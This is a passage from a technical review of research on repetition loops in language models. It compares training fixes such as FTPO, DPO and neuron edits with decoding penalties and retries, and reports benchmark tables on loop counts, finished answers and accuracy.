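| Name a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Put a verb into the past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |

HAPAX did much worse than ordinary training on tasks that require the model to take its answer from the prompt. It scored lower on all but one of the tasks in this group that showed a statistically significant difference. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, the averages were close, at 20.6% for ordinary training and 19.5% for HAPAX. HAPAX scored higher on 13 of the 22 tasks in this second group that showed a significant difference.

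Sentiment is among these 34 tasks, although its labels usually appear in the worked examples. Part of the ordinary model's success had come from copying labels. When Şahin and colleagues removed every example that shared the right answer, the ordinary model's sentiment score fell to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model's rose to 36.8%. Across all 34 tasks, the ordinary model then averaged 15.1% and the HAPAX model 22.1%, and HAPAX was ahead on 26 of the 28 significant differences.

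HAPAX therefore preserved the model's ability to infer a rule from examples but weakened its ability to reuse earlier text. A model trained this way would be a poor choice for editing code or quoting a document. Its loss on ordinary text was also much higher, at 3.76 after 5,000 steps compared with 2.67 for normal training. This is expected, because nearly a third of that text repeats earlier pairs of tokens.

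After the training, six of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the correct next token lowered its score, compared with two in the ordinary model. More suppression inside a model therefore does not guarantee that it suppresses the right tokens at the right times. The evidence comes from small models that scored low on many tasks, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

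Methods that target loops, such as token-level unlikelihood training, DITTO and FTPO, retain some information from which the model can learn when repetition is appropriate. HAPAX discards that information.

### Models that stop repeating too soon

Even without a penalty, a model can fail to produce repetition that the user wants and then fall into repetition that nobody requested. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied models that had to repeat a single word and drifted into unrelated text instead. In one example, LLaMA-1 stopped writing "poem" and began to describe the United States in the nineteenth century, then got stuck repeating the same sentences about industrialisation and population growth.

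The cause lies in how models handle the start of a text. Many attention heads give a large weight to the first token, whatever it is, and this "attention sink" helps models write fluently. Yona and colleagues traced how LLaMA-2 creates it and why a long run of one word disrupts it:

1. Heads in the first layer prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, and the resulting difference in its vector marks it as the first.
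2. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this mark and make the token's vector very large, which attracts attention in later layers.
3. In a long run of identical tokens, each token has little but copies of itself to attend to. The first layer marks it as if it began the text, and later layers give it far too much attention.

The problem appeared only after a word was repeated about 450 times in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B, and some words never caused it in LLaMA-2. These are older models, and a request to repeat a sentence eight times involves far fewer repeats.

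Yona and colleagues prove that as a run of one repeated word grows, the last token's vector approaches the one it would have if the word stood alone. The instruction at the start has a fixed length, so its share of the attention shrinks towards zero. Unlike a penalty, a model can take the user's request into account, but it gradually loses this advantage over a very long repetition.

Yona and colleagues repaired the fault without training. Their patch holds the responsible neuron at its normal value for every token after the first, and in their examples the model then kept repeating. Across five benchmarks and three models, scores changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 points, although Mistral-7B scored slightly lower on all five.

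Models can also repeat too much. In Wang and colleagues' tests, described earlier, models asked to repeat a token a set number of times often went far past that number. Both failures suggest that models follow requests for repetition well over short stretches but poorly over long ones.

### Whether learned control discriminates better

Without a penalty, the models copy text on request far better than they do with DRY, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B also looped often in structured output. These two models preserve needed repetition mainly because they suppress so little repetition of any kind, so their copying is little evidence that they can tell needed repetition from harmful repetition.

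A fair test needs a model that has learned to avoid loops. The FTPO results are encouraging for reasoning, since Liquid AI's benchmark scores rose after training, while DRY lowered the mathematics scores of models of similar size. A higher total can still hide some damage, because reducing loops raises the score on its own.

DeLoop offers the most direct evidence that training can separate useful repetition from useless repetition. Its training examples reject repeated tool calls only when they returned nothing new, and after training, the share of the agent's repeated calls that were useful more than doubled. Comparing tokens could not produce this result, because a useful call and a useless one can contain the same tokens and differ only in whether something has changed since the last call.

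Learned control therefore distinguishes harmful from needed repetition better than decoding penalties do in agents' tool calls, and probably in mathematical reasoning. For refrains, quotations and other requested copies, its advantage is still only theoretical, because no published test appears to have measured exact copying before and after FTPO. The success rates above 90% come from models that still loop.

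## Whether stopping the loop yields a finished answer

A loop count measures only repetition, but users also need the output to end and the answer to be right. After a fix removes every loop, the model can still write until it reaches its length limit or give a wrong answer. An output ends naturally if the model itself produces the end-of-text token.

### Editing a few neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop loops in Gemma 4 by changing the weights of a few neurons, with no further training. They searched for the neurons in three steps:

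1. They recorded an output that looped, then switched off the attention or the feed-forward network of one layer at a time. Layers where this strongly changed the probability of the loop's next token became candidates.
2. They scored every neuron in a candidate layer. At each position, they multiplied the neuron's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the log-probability of the loop's next token changes with that activation. The sum over all positions estimates how much the neuron supports the loop.
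3. They edited the top-ranked neurons, generated complete answers and counted the loops. An edit could set a neuron's output to zero, amplify it or reverse its sign.

The scores are only a rough guide. For two loops from the same prompt, the lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by about 10% in the E4B model and 20% in the 31B model.

The smallest model, E2B, shows why the third step matters. When it got stuck repeating the name of one constellation, three consecutive layers produced the name. Editing one of those layers only made the model repeat a different constellation. Reversing the sign of a single neuron a few layers earlier worked much better, removing all 13 loops from the 128 outputs that guided the search. At any one position, the neuron changed the probability of the repeated name by less than 0.01 percentage points, but these small effects seem to add up over hundreds of tokens.

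That result did not carry over to new prompts and random seeds. On 96 new outputs, the one-neuron edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4, removing 5 and introducing 3. Natural endings fell from 90 to 81.

Edits to more components did better, at least by the loop count. Each row below covers 96 new outputs of up to 1,536 tokens.

| Model | Edit | Outputs with loops | Natural endings |
|---|---|---|---|
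| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 → 1 | 90 → 81 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 → 2 | 85 → 87 |
| 26B | 3 routed experts | 9 → 6 | 50 → 50 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 → 3 | 57 → 60 |
| All four | | 46 → 12 | 282 → 278 |

So 34 fewer outputs contained a loop, but the number of finished outputs did not increase, partly because the larger models often reached the low limit while still reasoning.

The loop reduction is also less general than it appears from the totals. Four of the six new prompts were rewordings of prompts from the search, and all the loops occurred on those four. Lazaridis and colleagues also made five random edits in each model, each the same size as the chosen edit. The chosen edit beat all five in E4B, and in 31B with its reasoning mode on. In 26B it was no better than a random edit.

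### FTPO and neuron edits on the same prompts

The same paper has the most useful independent test of FTPO, which trains a model at the token where a loop begins. Lazaridis and colleagues followed Liquid AI's recipe on Qwen3.5-4B and compared the result with an edit of 100 neurons. They tested both on 400 prompts that neither fix had used, with a temperature close to zero and a limit of 4,000 tokens. The loop counts below come from Liquid AI's detector.

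| | No fix | Neuron edit | FTPO, stopped early | FTPO, full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with loops | 181 | 104 | 0 | 26 |
| Original loops removed | – | 111 | 181 | 165 |
| Of these, ended naturally | – | 57 | 68 | 48 |
| Of these, reached the limit | – | 54 | 113 | 117 |
| GSM8K score | 88.2% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 15.4% |

FTPO removed all 181 loops, but only 68 of those outputs then ended naturally. The neuron edit removed far fewer loops and still produced 57 natural endings. Over all 400 prompts, natural endings rose from 95 to 166 with the edit and to 189 with FTPO, so the two methods differ much less in natural endings than in loops removed.

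A model that reaches the limit is not always stuck. Without any fix, 305 outputs reached it, and at least 124 contained no detected loop. Many of these prompts evidently need more than 4,000 tokens. Some of the 113 outputs may therefore have been on their way to an answer, while others may have kept correcting themselves in different words. Lazaridis and colleagues did not separate the two groups, so the 113 are better described as unfinished than as failed.

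The last column of the table supports Liquid AI's warning about overtraining. The two FTPO versions differed only in whether training stopped early. Training for a full pass through the examples left 26 loops and sharply lowered six of seven benchmark scores.

FTPO brought no net gain on Gemma 4 E4B, where four loops disappeared and four new ones appeared, leaving 18 in 96 outputs. The recipe yielded only 2,080 training pairs for this model, compared with 20,000 for Qwen3.5-4B. The kind of loop may also matter, since 12 of the 14 loops that E4B produced on the original list prompts were collapsed lists, which Liquid AI's detector often misses and so leaves out of the training examples. The three-neuron edit reduced the same 18 loops to 2, but it had been selected using very similar prompts, which gave it an advantage.

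### When the model lacks the fact

Lazaridis and colleagues also tested the two largest Gemma 4 models with higher limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. They requested the episodes of *The Wire*, the episodes of *Firefly* and the 88 constellations, three prompts that often cause loops. Each row covers 48 outputs with the reasoning mode on. The penalty is multiplicative and set to 1.15.

| Model | Fix | Loops | Self-correction up to the limit | Natural endings |
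|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | None | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | Penalty | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B | Edit | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B | Both | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B | None | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | Penalty | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B | Edit | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B | Both | 7 | 19 | 20 |

In the last row, two more outputs ended naturally after the detector had flagged them as loops.

The edits reduced loops in both models, but self-correction replaced them and fewer outputs finished. The penalty doubled the number of natural endings in the 26B model. In the 31B model, it halved the loops but hardly increased the number of natural endings.

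A missing fact would explain this pattern. In the self-correction loop over one title from *The Wire*, for example, the model may have learned the title only weakly. If so, it has no better answer to produce, and each attempt to correct itself leads back to the same title. An edit that suppresses exact copying changes the wording of the loop but does not reduce the uncertainty. Duan and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models usually begin to loop when their reasoning has reached an impasse.

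Lazaridis and colleagues say this explanation is consistent with their results, but they have not proved it. If it is right, the model could end the cycle by writing "I don't know" in place of the title or by looking the title up, but none of the fixes in the table trains it to do either. A penalty may push the model out of the cycle, but the list it then completes can still contain a wrong title, and the table counts that list anyway because it records only whether the output ended.

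Suppressing self-correction directly is risky because models also need to check their work. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited 31B model wrote a complete list of constellations in five of eight runs, after going through the alphabet to check for missing ones. The edited model did this in only one run. In the others, it left out the final check and then corrected itself endlessly. For the 26B model, Lazaridis and colleagues switched off the experts that were most active during long self-correction. This made the model loop in five of eight runs when asked to list Pokémon, a prompt on which it had not looped before.

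### Right answers on mathematics problems

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems. The model card *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, which one developer published on Hugging Face, compares FTPO with a multiplicative penalty on Qwen3.5-9B. The developer trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model, on 5,361 pairs. These covered short loops, jumps back to earlier text and repeated self-checks, a wider range than the verbatim loops in Liquid AI's recipe. The penalty was 1.10, applied over the last 256 tokens.

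A single developer did this work and has withdrawn several earlier claims. In the original test, 70 of the 100 problems had also been used to make training pairs, and the adapter's headline result was a rise from 61% to 75%. The new test uses 153 problems from MATH-500 that were not used for training pairs, and the rise is from 54.2% to 68.0%. On the card, the developer had also attributed the loops to compression of the model's cache, the memory that holds attention data for earlier tokens, but the untrained model looped on 48.4% of problems with or without compression.

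Some runs in the new test still used a compressed cache and others did not. All of them had a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Fix | Cache | Correct | Outputs with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | uncompressed | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| Penalty | uncompressed | 63.4% | 12.4% |
| None | compressed | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| Penalty | compressed | 61.4% (calculated) | – |
| Adapter | compressed | 68.0% | 19.6% or 26.8%, depending on the training |
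| Adapter and penalty | compressed | 69.9% | 7.2% |

The calculated figure comes from the card's counts of individual problems. Compared with no fix, the adapter corrected 26 wrong answers and made 5 right ones wrong, while the penalty corrected 21 and made 10 wrong. The untrained model solved 83 problems with a compressed cache. Adding the adapter's net gain of 21 gives 104, which matches the reported 68.0%. Adding the penalty's net gain of 11 would give 94, or 61.4%.

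The penalty therefore removed more loops, but the adapter produced more correct answers. The developer reports that the penalty can stop the model from stating its conclusion. That would be unsurprising, because a conclusion usually repeats numbers and expressions from the working.

Adding the adapter to the penalty corrected 16 wrong answers and made 3 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 8.5 percentage points. The card reports a headline gain of 6.5 points because it compares a compressed run with an uncompressed one. Adding the penalty to the adapter reduced loops further but did not significantly change the number of correct answers.

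The results were very different with a higher limit of about 32,000 tokens and a larger cache budget. The untrained model solved 72.5% of the problems even though it looped on 57.5% of them. The adapter raised accuracy to 86.9%, lowered the loop rate to 34.0% and cut the average output from 15,671 to 8,401 tokens. Adding the penalty halved the remaining loop rate, with no significant effect on accuracy.

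In 18 of the 153 long runs, the untrained model found the right answer and then kept rechecking it until it reached the limit. One of these outputs contained the same 228-word passage 71 times. All 18 count as successes in an accuracy score, although a user would have had to wait for, and perhaps pay for, thousands of useless tokens. A low loop rate can also be misleading, because a model can avoid loops and still leave answers unfinished.

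The size of the adapter's benefit is uncertain. Two training runs with identical settings scored 66 and 72 on a set of 100 problems. Three adapters trained in different ways on the same pairs scored between 67.3% and 68.0% on the new test, which is reassuring, but all three modify the same model.

Tests of other penalties were no more consistent. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at a temperature of 0.6.

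| Penalty | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 90.8% | 37.9% | 43.4% |
| Multiplicative | 86.1% | 87.2% | 25.8% | 49.5% |
| Presence | 89.6% | 89.8% | 41.7% | 48.5% |
| Frequency | 78.5% | 43.8% | 13.3% | 36.9% |

The frequency penalty severely hurt performance, as expected in long reasoning, where its deductions keep growing. The presence penalty lowered scores by about a point at most and raised them on the two hardest tests. Xie and colleagues conclude that penalties are too unpredictable to use on reasoning models, but given these figures, that seems too harsh on the presence penalty.

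### Loops that token penalties miss

On some models and tasks, the standard penalties do not even reduce the loops. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted Qwen3.8-27B so that every token is a single byte, such as one English letter, which shrank its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. When the converted model repeated itself in agent tasks, presence and frequency penalties had no effect.

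This is because a text of a few sentences already contains nearly every common byte. A presence penalty then subtracts the same amount from all their logits, so their relative probabilities don't change. A frequency penalty lowers some of these bytes more than others, but the differences mostly reflect spelling. In English, it lowers "e" more than "k" whether or not the text is looping. Zhang and colleagues give no measurements for the penalties, so the argument rests mainly on this explanation.

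Penalising sequences of bytes is difficult because ordinary spelling consists of repeated sequences. In earlier versions of the model, a rule against repeated bytes intervened at 41% of steps. DRY with its default settings would probably have the same problem, since it starts penalising after a match of only two tokens.

Token penalties can also fail with an ordinary vocabulary. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that documents banking software. Its model looped in a different way on each of three tasks: writing out the business rules contained in a piece of code, listing the methods that the code calls, and producing text from which another program draws a flow chart.

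| Loop | No fix | Presence penalty of 1.2 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical business rules | 13–30% | 0% | 0% |
| The same method name | 60% | not effective | 2% |
| The word "endif" in a flow chart | 45% | not effective | 0% |

The penalty eliminated the business-rule loops, which had affected 9 of 30 outputs in the same run. The paper reporting the run does not explain why the penalty failed on the other two kinds. A likely reason, based on Chen and Wang's account, is that a token becomes more probable with every copy, so a fixed deduction cannot keep offsetting the increase. A flow chart also needs one "endif" for every "if", so a penalty strong enough to stop the loop could damage correct charts.

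The DPO training data paired correct outputs with outputs in which a line recurred 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. Training took 15 to 18 GPU-hours for each kind of loop. The test sets had only 25 to 30 cases each, which makes the 2% odd, because a single failure among 25 outputs would be 4%.

Like retraining, beam search with five candidate texts eliminated all three loops, provided that the search stopped as soon as it had five complete texts. Without this setting, 60% of runs still contained repetition, and the average batch took 92 minutes instead of 28. The candidates needed about five times as much cache memory. Stopping early presumably helps because it favours texts that have already ended over texts that are still growing.

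All these results concern repetition and running time. Wang, Zou and Min did not measure whether the documents were correct, so a list without loops could still have left out a business rule.

### Cutting the loop and trying again

Developers can also let a loop begin, detect it and try again. This leaves the weights and token probabilities unchanged, and harms an output only if the detector raises a false alarm.

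Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, tested this on a pruned version of Ornith-1.5-122B that loops very often. The original is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer uses only 8 of its 256 routed experts per token. Jha kept 64 experts per layer to fit the model into a file of about 12 gigabytes. On 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which runs the finished code against hidden tests, the pruned model solved 71 and looped until it reached the limit on 44. The unpruned model, with its weights compressed to the same degree, solved 107 and never looped to the limit.

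A presence penalty of 1.5 raised the number of solved problems to 86 and lowered the number of loops at the limit to 25. The penalty covered the last 20,480 tokens because many repeated blocks were longer than the default window of 64 tokens. On another 124 problems, it increased the number solved only from 74 to 80, which could be due to chance.

Jha then added a program that checks the end of the output every 256 characters for a repeating block of up to 6,000 characters. It stops the output when the final stretch of text, at least five blocks and at least 200 characters long, matches the text one block earlier. "The bridge crosses the river." would have to appear about eight times in a row. On saved outputs, the program would have stopped 72 of the 74 that had run to the limit, after a median of about 6,000 tokens. It would also have stopped 2 of the 360 that went on to solve their problem.

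After a stop, the model starts the problem again with a new random seed, up to three attempts in total. On 130 new problems with the presence penalty on, it solved 89 on the first attempt and 104 when retries were included. Retrying works because sampling can produce different text the next time. Under greedy decoding, the model would normally write the same loop again.

Retries help less when most attempts loop. Laguna-S-2.1, another model that Jha pruned to a quarter of its experts, looped in 220 of 293 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 75% chance of looping, the model would loop three times in a row on 42% of problems. In the test, it was still looping after the third attempt on 55 of 130 problems, also 42%. The pruned model solved 36 problems, and the unpruned one solved 119.

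Other methods keep the reasoning from before the loop. Xie and colleagues trained a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at every paragraph break. After two repetitive paragraphs in a row, a program cuts the text there and adds a prompt to complete the answer within a fixed number of tokens.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 89.8% | 90.8% | 37.9% |
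| Cut only | 78.2% | 83.2% | 29.2% |
| Cut and continued | 89.7% | 89.6% | 37.9% |

Cutting alone lost many correct answers, and continuing after the cut recovered nearly all of them. But continuing did not raise accuracy above its original level, so the main benefit is shorter output. Under greedy decoding, the average length of a GPQA answer fell from 12,974 to 6,027 tokens, while accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Some outputs looped again after the cut.

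Jha's retries probably gained more because a new attempt can avoid the mistake that led to the loop, whereas a continuation builds on text that contains it. The models and tasks differ too much to be sure of this.

A system can also rerun the problem on a better model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a program that does this for models with 2-bit weights. When the reasoning becomes repetitive, the program uses an answer that has already appeared in it. If there is none, it reruns the problem on the 16-bit version of the model. The 16-bit version can supply knowledge or skill that the compressed model has lost, which a repetition penalty cannot do.

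The simplest remedy is to force the model to answer. When the reasoning uses up its budget, the software behind the model card can end it and write the opening of the final answer, leaving the model to fill in only the value. On 49 AIME problems, this increased the number of correct answers from 27 to 35 by correctly completing 8 of the 22 unfinished runs, and it made no correct answer wrong. Most of the other 14 runs then gave a wrong answer close to the right one.

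The byte-level model shows most clearly that stopping a loop can yield a finished answer without yielding a correct one. Zhang and colleagues added a guard that ends the reasoning or the answer when it exceeds a budget or loops for too long. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, accuracy with reasoning rose from 48.0% to 60.6%, or 120 correct answers. Successive versions of the guard raised the number of outputs that closed properly from 126 to all 198, but the number of correct answers stayed at 120. The original model, with its normal vocabulary, answered 170 correctly.

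### Training on top of a penalty and retries

A model that already has a penalty and three attempts is a demanding baseline for training. Jha trained small corrections to the remaining experts in the pruned Ornith model, so that each layer's output came closer to the unpruned model's. Jha also restored two of the removed experts in each layer. With the same penalty and retries, this version solved 116 of the 130 new problems, compared with 104 for the baseline. Jha had fixed the methods, problems and criteria before the test.

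| Model | Version | Solved | Wrong answer | Still looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith-1.5-122B | Pruned | 104 | 16 | 9 |
| Ornith-1.5-122B | Pruned and corrected | 116 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Pruned | 63 | 40 | 26 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Pruned and corrected | 109 | 10 | 9 |
| Laguna-S-2.1 | Pruned | 36 | 39 | 55 |
| Laguna-S-2.1 | Pruned and corrected | 57 | 49 | 24 |

In the first two models, the corrections removed more wrong answers than loops, so most of the benefit probably came from better reasoning. In Laguna-S-2.1, 31 fewer problems ended in a loop, but only 21 more were solved, and 10 more ended in a wrong answer. A few problems failed in ways other than looping or giving a wrong answer.

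Some of these gains may come from the restored experts rather than the training. The corrected Ornith model took 1.7 times as long to run. But the comparison counts only the gains from training that a penalty and retries had failed to recover, which few studies of repetition do.

Following Lazaridis and colleagues, Jha also tried a change to the weights that took less compute, editing four attention heads that were active during loops. The edit raised the number of solved problems from 71 to 81 on the set used to design it, but lowered the number from 74 to 68 on new problems.

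Training directly against repetition can also reduce bad outputs while making answers less accurate. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to make their byte-level model prefer its clean outputs to its repetitive or overlong ones. The share of bad outputs fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. Accuracy was 92.7% when they fine-tuned the model on its own clean outputs before DPO.

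A further round reduced bad outputs to 0.2%, but by then the model had almost stopped reasoning. In 211 of 252 outputs, its reasoning was shorter than 60 characters. The training pairs had favoured the shortest correct reasoning, so the model had learned to keep its reasoning short. Zhang and colleagues later changed the pairs so that the reasoning in the preferred output is at least a quarter as long as that in the rejected one.

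### The results together

The arrows compare each fix with the same model without it. For the last two Ornith rows, the comparison is with the fix in the row above, on the 130 new problems.

| Study and model | Fix | Loops | Finished or correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazaridis and colleagues, four Gemma 4 models | Neuron and expert edits | 46 → 12 of 384 | 282 → 278 ended |
| Same study, Gemma 4 E4B | FTPO | 18 → 18 of 96 | – |
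| Same study, Qwen3.5-4B | Neuron edit | 181 → 104 of 400 | 95 → 166 ended |
| Same study, Qwen3.5-4B | FTPO | 181 → 0 of 400 | 95 → 189 ended |
| Model card, Qwen3.5-9B, uncompressed cache | Multiplicative penalty | 48.4% → 12.4% | 55.6% → 63.4% correct |
| Same card, compressed cache | FTPO adapter | 48.4% → 19.6% or 26.8% | 54.2% → 68.0% correct |
| Same card, compressed cache | Adapter and penalty | 48.4% → 7.2% | 54.2% → 69.9% correct |
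| Jha, pruned Ornith | Presence penalty | 44 → 25 of 120 | 71 → 86 solved |
| Same study | Retries added | – | 89 → 104 of 130 solved |
| Same study | Corrections and restored experts added | 9 → 4 of 130 | 104 → 116 solved |
| Xie and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Cut and continue | – | 90.8% → 89.6% correct on MATH-500 |
| Zhang and colleagues, byte-level models | Guard at decoding | – | 48.0% → 60.6% correct on GPQA |
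| Same study | DPO alone | 11.9% → 7.7% bad outputs | 97.7% → 80.7% correct on GSM8K |
| Wang, Zou and Min, banking software | Presence penalty | Solved one of three kinds | Not measured |
| Same study | DPO | Nearly eliminated all three kinds | Not measured |

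## What the comparison says about training fixes and inference-time patches

There is good evidence that a decoding patch can hide a model's tendency to repeat itself, but little evidence that training removes that tendency. People who object that a patch treats only the symptom, whether of repetition or of many other faults, assume that training removes the fault itself.

### Whether a patch hides the fault

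A repetition penalty leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the loops can return when someone turns the penalty off. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap for a similar reason.

A patch can also distort comparisons between models, as in tests of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 262 of the harder MATH-500 problems, using greedy decoding with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table shows the share of correct answers.

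| Weights | No penalty | Repetition penalty of 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 72.1% | 76.0% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 4-bit | 67.6% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| 2-bit | 40.5% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 63.4% |

Without a penalty, going from 16 bits to 2 lowered the model's score by 31.6 points. With a penalty of 1.3 on both versions, the drop was 13.7 points. A developer who turned the penalty on only for the 2-bit version, because that version looped more, would see a drop of 8.7 points and underestimate the damage.

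But the penalty also helped to show what was wrong with the 2-bit model. It raised accuracy by 22.9 points without adding any knowledge of mathematics, so much of the damage probably came from the model failing to finish its answers. Sukthanker and colleagues did not measure loops with the penalty on, so they cannot confirm this directly.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, reached a similar conclusion without using a penalty. They pruned reasoning models and tested them on MATH-500 problems that the original models had solved. When they removed 60% of the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B instead of 50%, the share of answers that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60%, about four in ten of the unfinished outputs on the benchmark already contained the right answer,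 typically after about 2,100 tokens.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) concludes, however, that loops do not fully explain why models lose reasoning ability when developers compress them by removing whole layers.

A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its decoding settings. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an extreme case from CyberMetric, a test of cybersecurity knowledge. The test's documentation specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its published program does not set one. The model Primus-Merged answered the same 500 questions with greedy decoding and with the documented sampling. It scored 17.2% under one setting and 57.2% under the other, and the difference came largely from whether it gave its answers in the required format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers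 to run a trained model and its baseline through the same test, since a gap between scores from different sources may reflect only differences in testing methods.

The same caution applies to the results for FTPO, which come mainly from low temperatures and may overstate the benefit at recommended settings.

### Whether training removes the fault

Training could reduce repetition by changing the internal mechanism that produces it or by making the model use that mechanism less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, call the first "rewriting" and the second "reweighting". They looked for the difference in three steps:

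1. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish repetitive from normal text by the activity of a model's neurons. In each of 23 models, it selected between 20 and 61 neurons.
2. They found the main directions in which the joint activity of these neurons varies. Together, these directions form a subspace, a small region of the model's possible internal states. Amplifying activity in this subspace increased repetition in every model they tested.
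3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to repeat more or to repeat less, and compared the subspace before and after.

Training used supervised fine-tuning on example texts, DPO on pairs of texts, or fine-tuning followed by DPO. In the table, an overlap of 1 means the subspace did not move, and 0 means the new subspace is perpendicular to the old one. Retention compares how well the old and new subspaces separate repetitive from normal text in the trained model, and a value near 1 means the old one still works about as well as the new one. The last column gives the share of repeated three-character sequences in the model's output.

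| Training | Goal | Overlap | Retention | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | more | 0.69 | 0.94 | 72.3% |
| Fine-tuning | less | 0.71 | 0.94 | 37.2% |
| DPO | more | 0.96 | 1.10 | 40.3% |
| DPO | less | 0.92 | 1.05 | 43.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | more | 0.60 | 0.90 | 94.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | less | 0.60 | 0.70 | 56.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to rewrite the mechanism, while DPO mainly reweights it. For repetition, the evidence about DPO is weak, because the model trained with DPO to repeat less repeated slightly more than the one trained to repeat more. DPO had hardly changed the behaviour, so it is unsurprising that the subspace stayed the same.

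Fine-tuning moved the subspace, but the retention of 0.94 suggests that it left much of the old mechanism in place. Even in the last row, where retention fell furthest, the old directions carried a good deal of information about repetition. None of the six runs shows that training removed the fault.

The last row also shows that the probability a model gives to repetitive text can be a misleading measure of whether training reduced repetition. Adding DPO to fine-tuning lowered the probability that the model gave to repetitive example texts from 92.0% to 59.6%, but repetition in the text that the model wrote itself rose from 37.2% to 56.5%.

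DPO's effect here is unusually weak. DeLoop and Liquid AI's earlier recipe both used DPO to remove most loops. Nobody appears to have examined an FTPO-trained model in this way. A useful experiment would be to amplify the old subspace in one. If the loops came back, that would show the training had left the mechanism intact.

### How long a trained fix lasts

A penalty still applies after any change to the weights, though its best strength may differ. In the quantization experiment, raising the penalty from 1.2 to 1.3 did not improve the 16-bit model but improved the 2-bit model by another 3.1 points.

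Learned control is more fragile than a decoding penalty. Further pretraining can undo it, as it apparently did in the smallest Jais 3 model. Lee and colleagues found that pruning also brings loops back in Llama models. They had not trained the original models against loops, so their result concerns control learned in ordinary training. Control from training aimed specifically at loops might survive pruning better or worse.

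Nguyen and colleagues measured separately how pruning affects the start of repetition and its continuation. They gave the pruned models correct reasoning from the original model, cut at a point where the text already determined the answer, and let them continue. They counted a paragraph as repetitive if it shared enough eight-word sequences with an earlier one. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025:

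| Weights removed | Chance of a repetitive paragraph after a new one | Chance of a repetitive paragraph after a repetitive one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 28.3% |
| 60% | 6.4% | 32.7% |
| 70% | 8.5% | 30.7% |

Removing half the weights made the model somewhat more likely to start repeating itself and about ten times as likely to keep repeating once it had started. A fix that acts only on the first token of a loop may therefore not be enough for a pruned model.

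The damage depends heavily on the compression method. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) compares two methods that each aim to leave out half the weights of the same 7-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500 problems, 96.8% of answers were degenerate with TEAL, an existing method, compared with 2.2% with the paper's own method.

Quantization increases repetition only slightly until it becomes severe. In Sukthanker and colleagues' test without a repetition penalty, the share of repeated 4-grams was 39% at 16 bits, 41% at 4 bits and 67% at 2 bits. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* reports that with 2-bit weights, more loops begin both before and after the model has found an answer.

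No published test appears to have trained a model with FTPO, quantized it and counted the loops again. This is a serious gap because many people run small models in quantized form, and quantization might bring the loops back. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's token probabilities before and after 3-bit quantization. The probabilities changed most where the model was already uncertain, and the most affected tokens included "Wait" and "Alternatively", which Liquid AI found often begin loops.

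FTPO works at such points and, by design, leaves the better tokens only slightly ahead. In the earlier bridge example, "It" led "The" by 0.4 logits after training. A quantization error of half a logit could put "The" back in first place and restart the loop.

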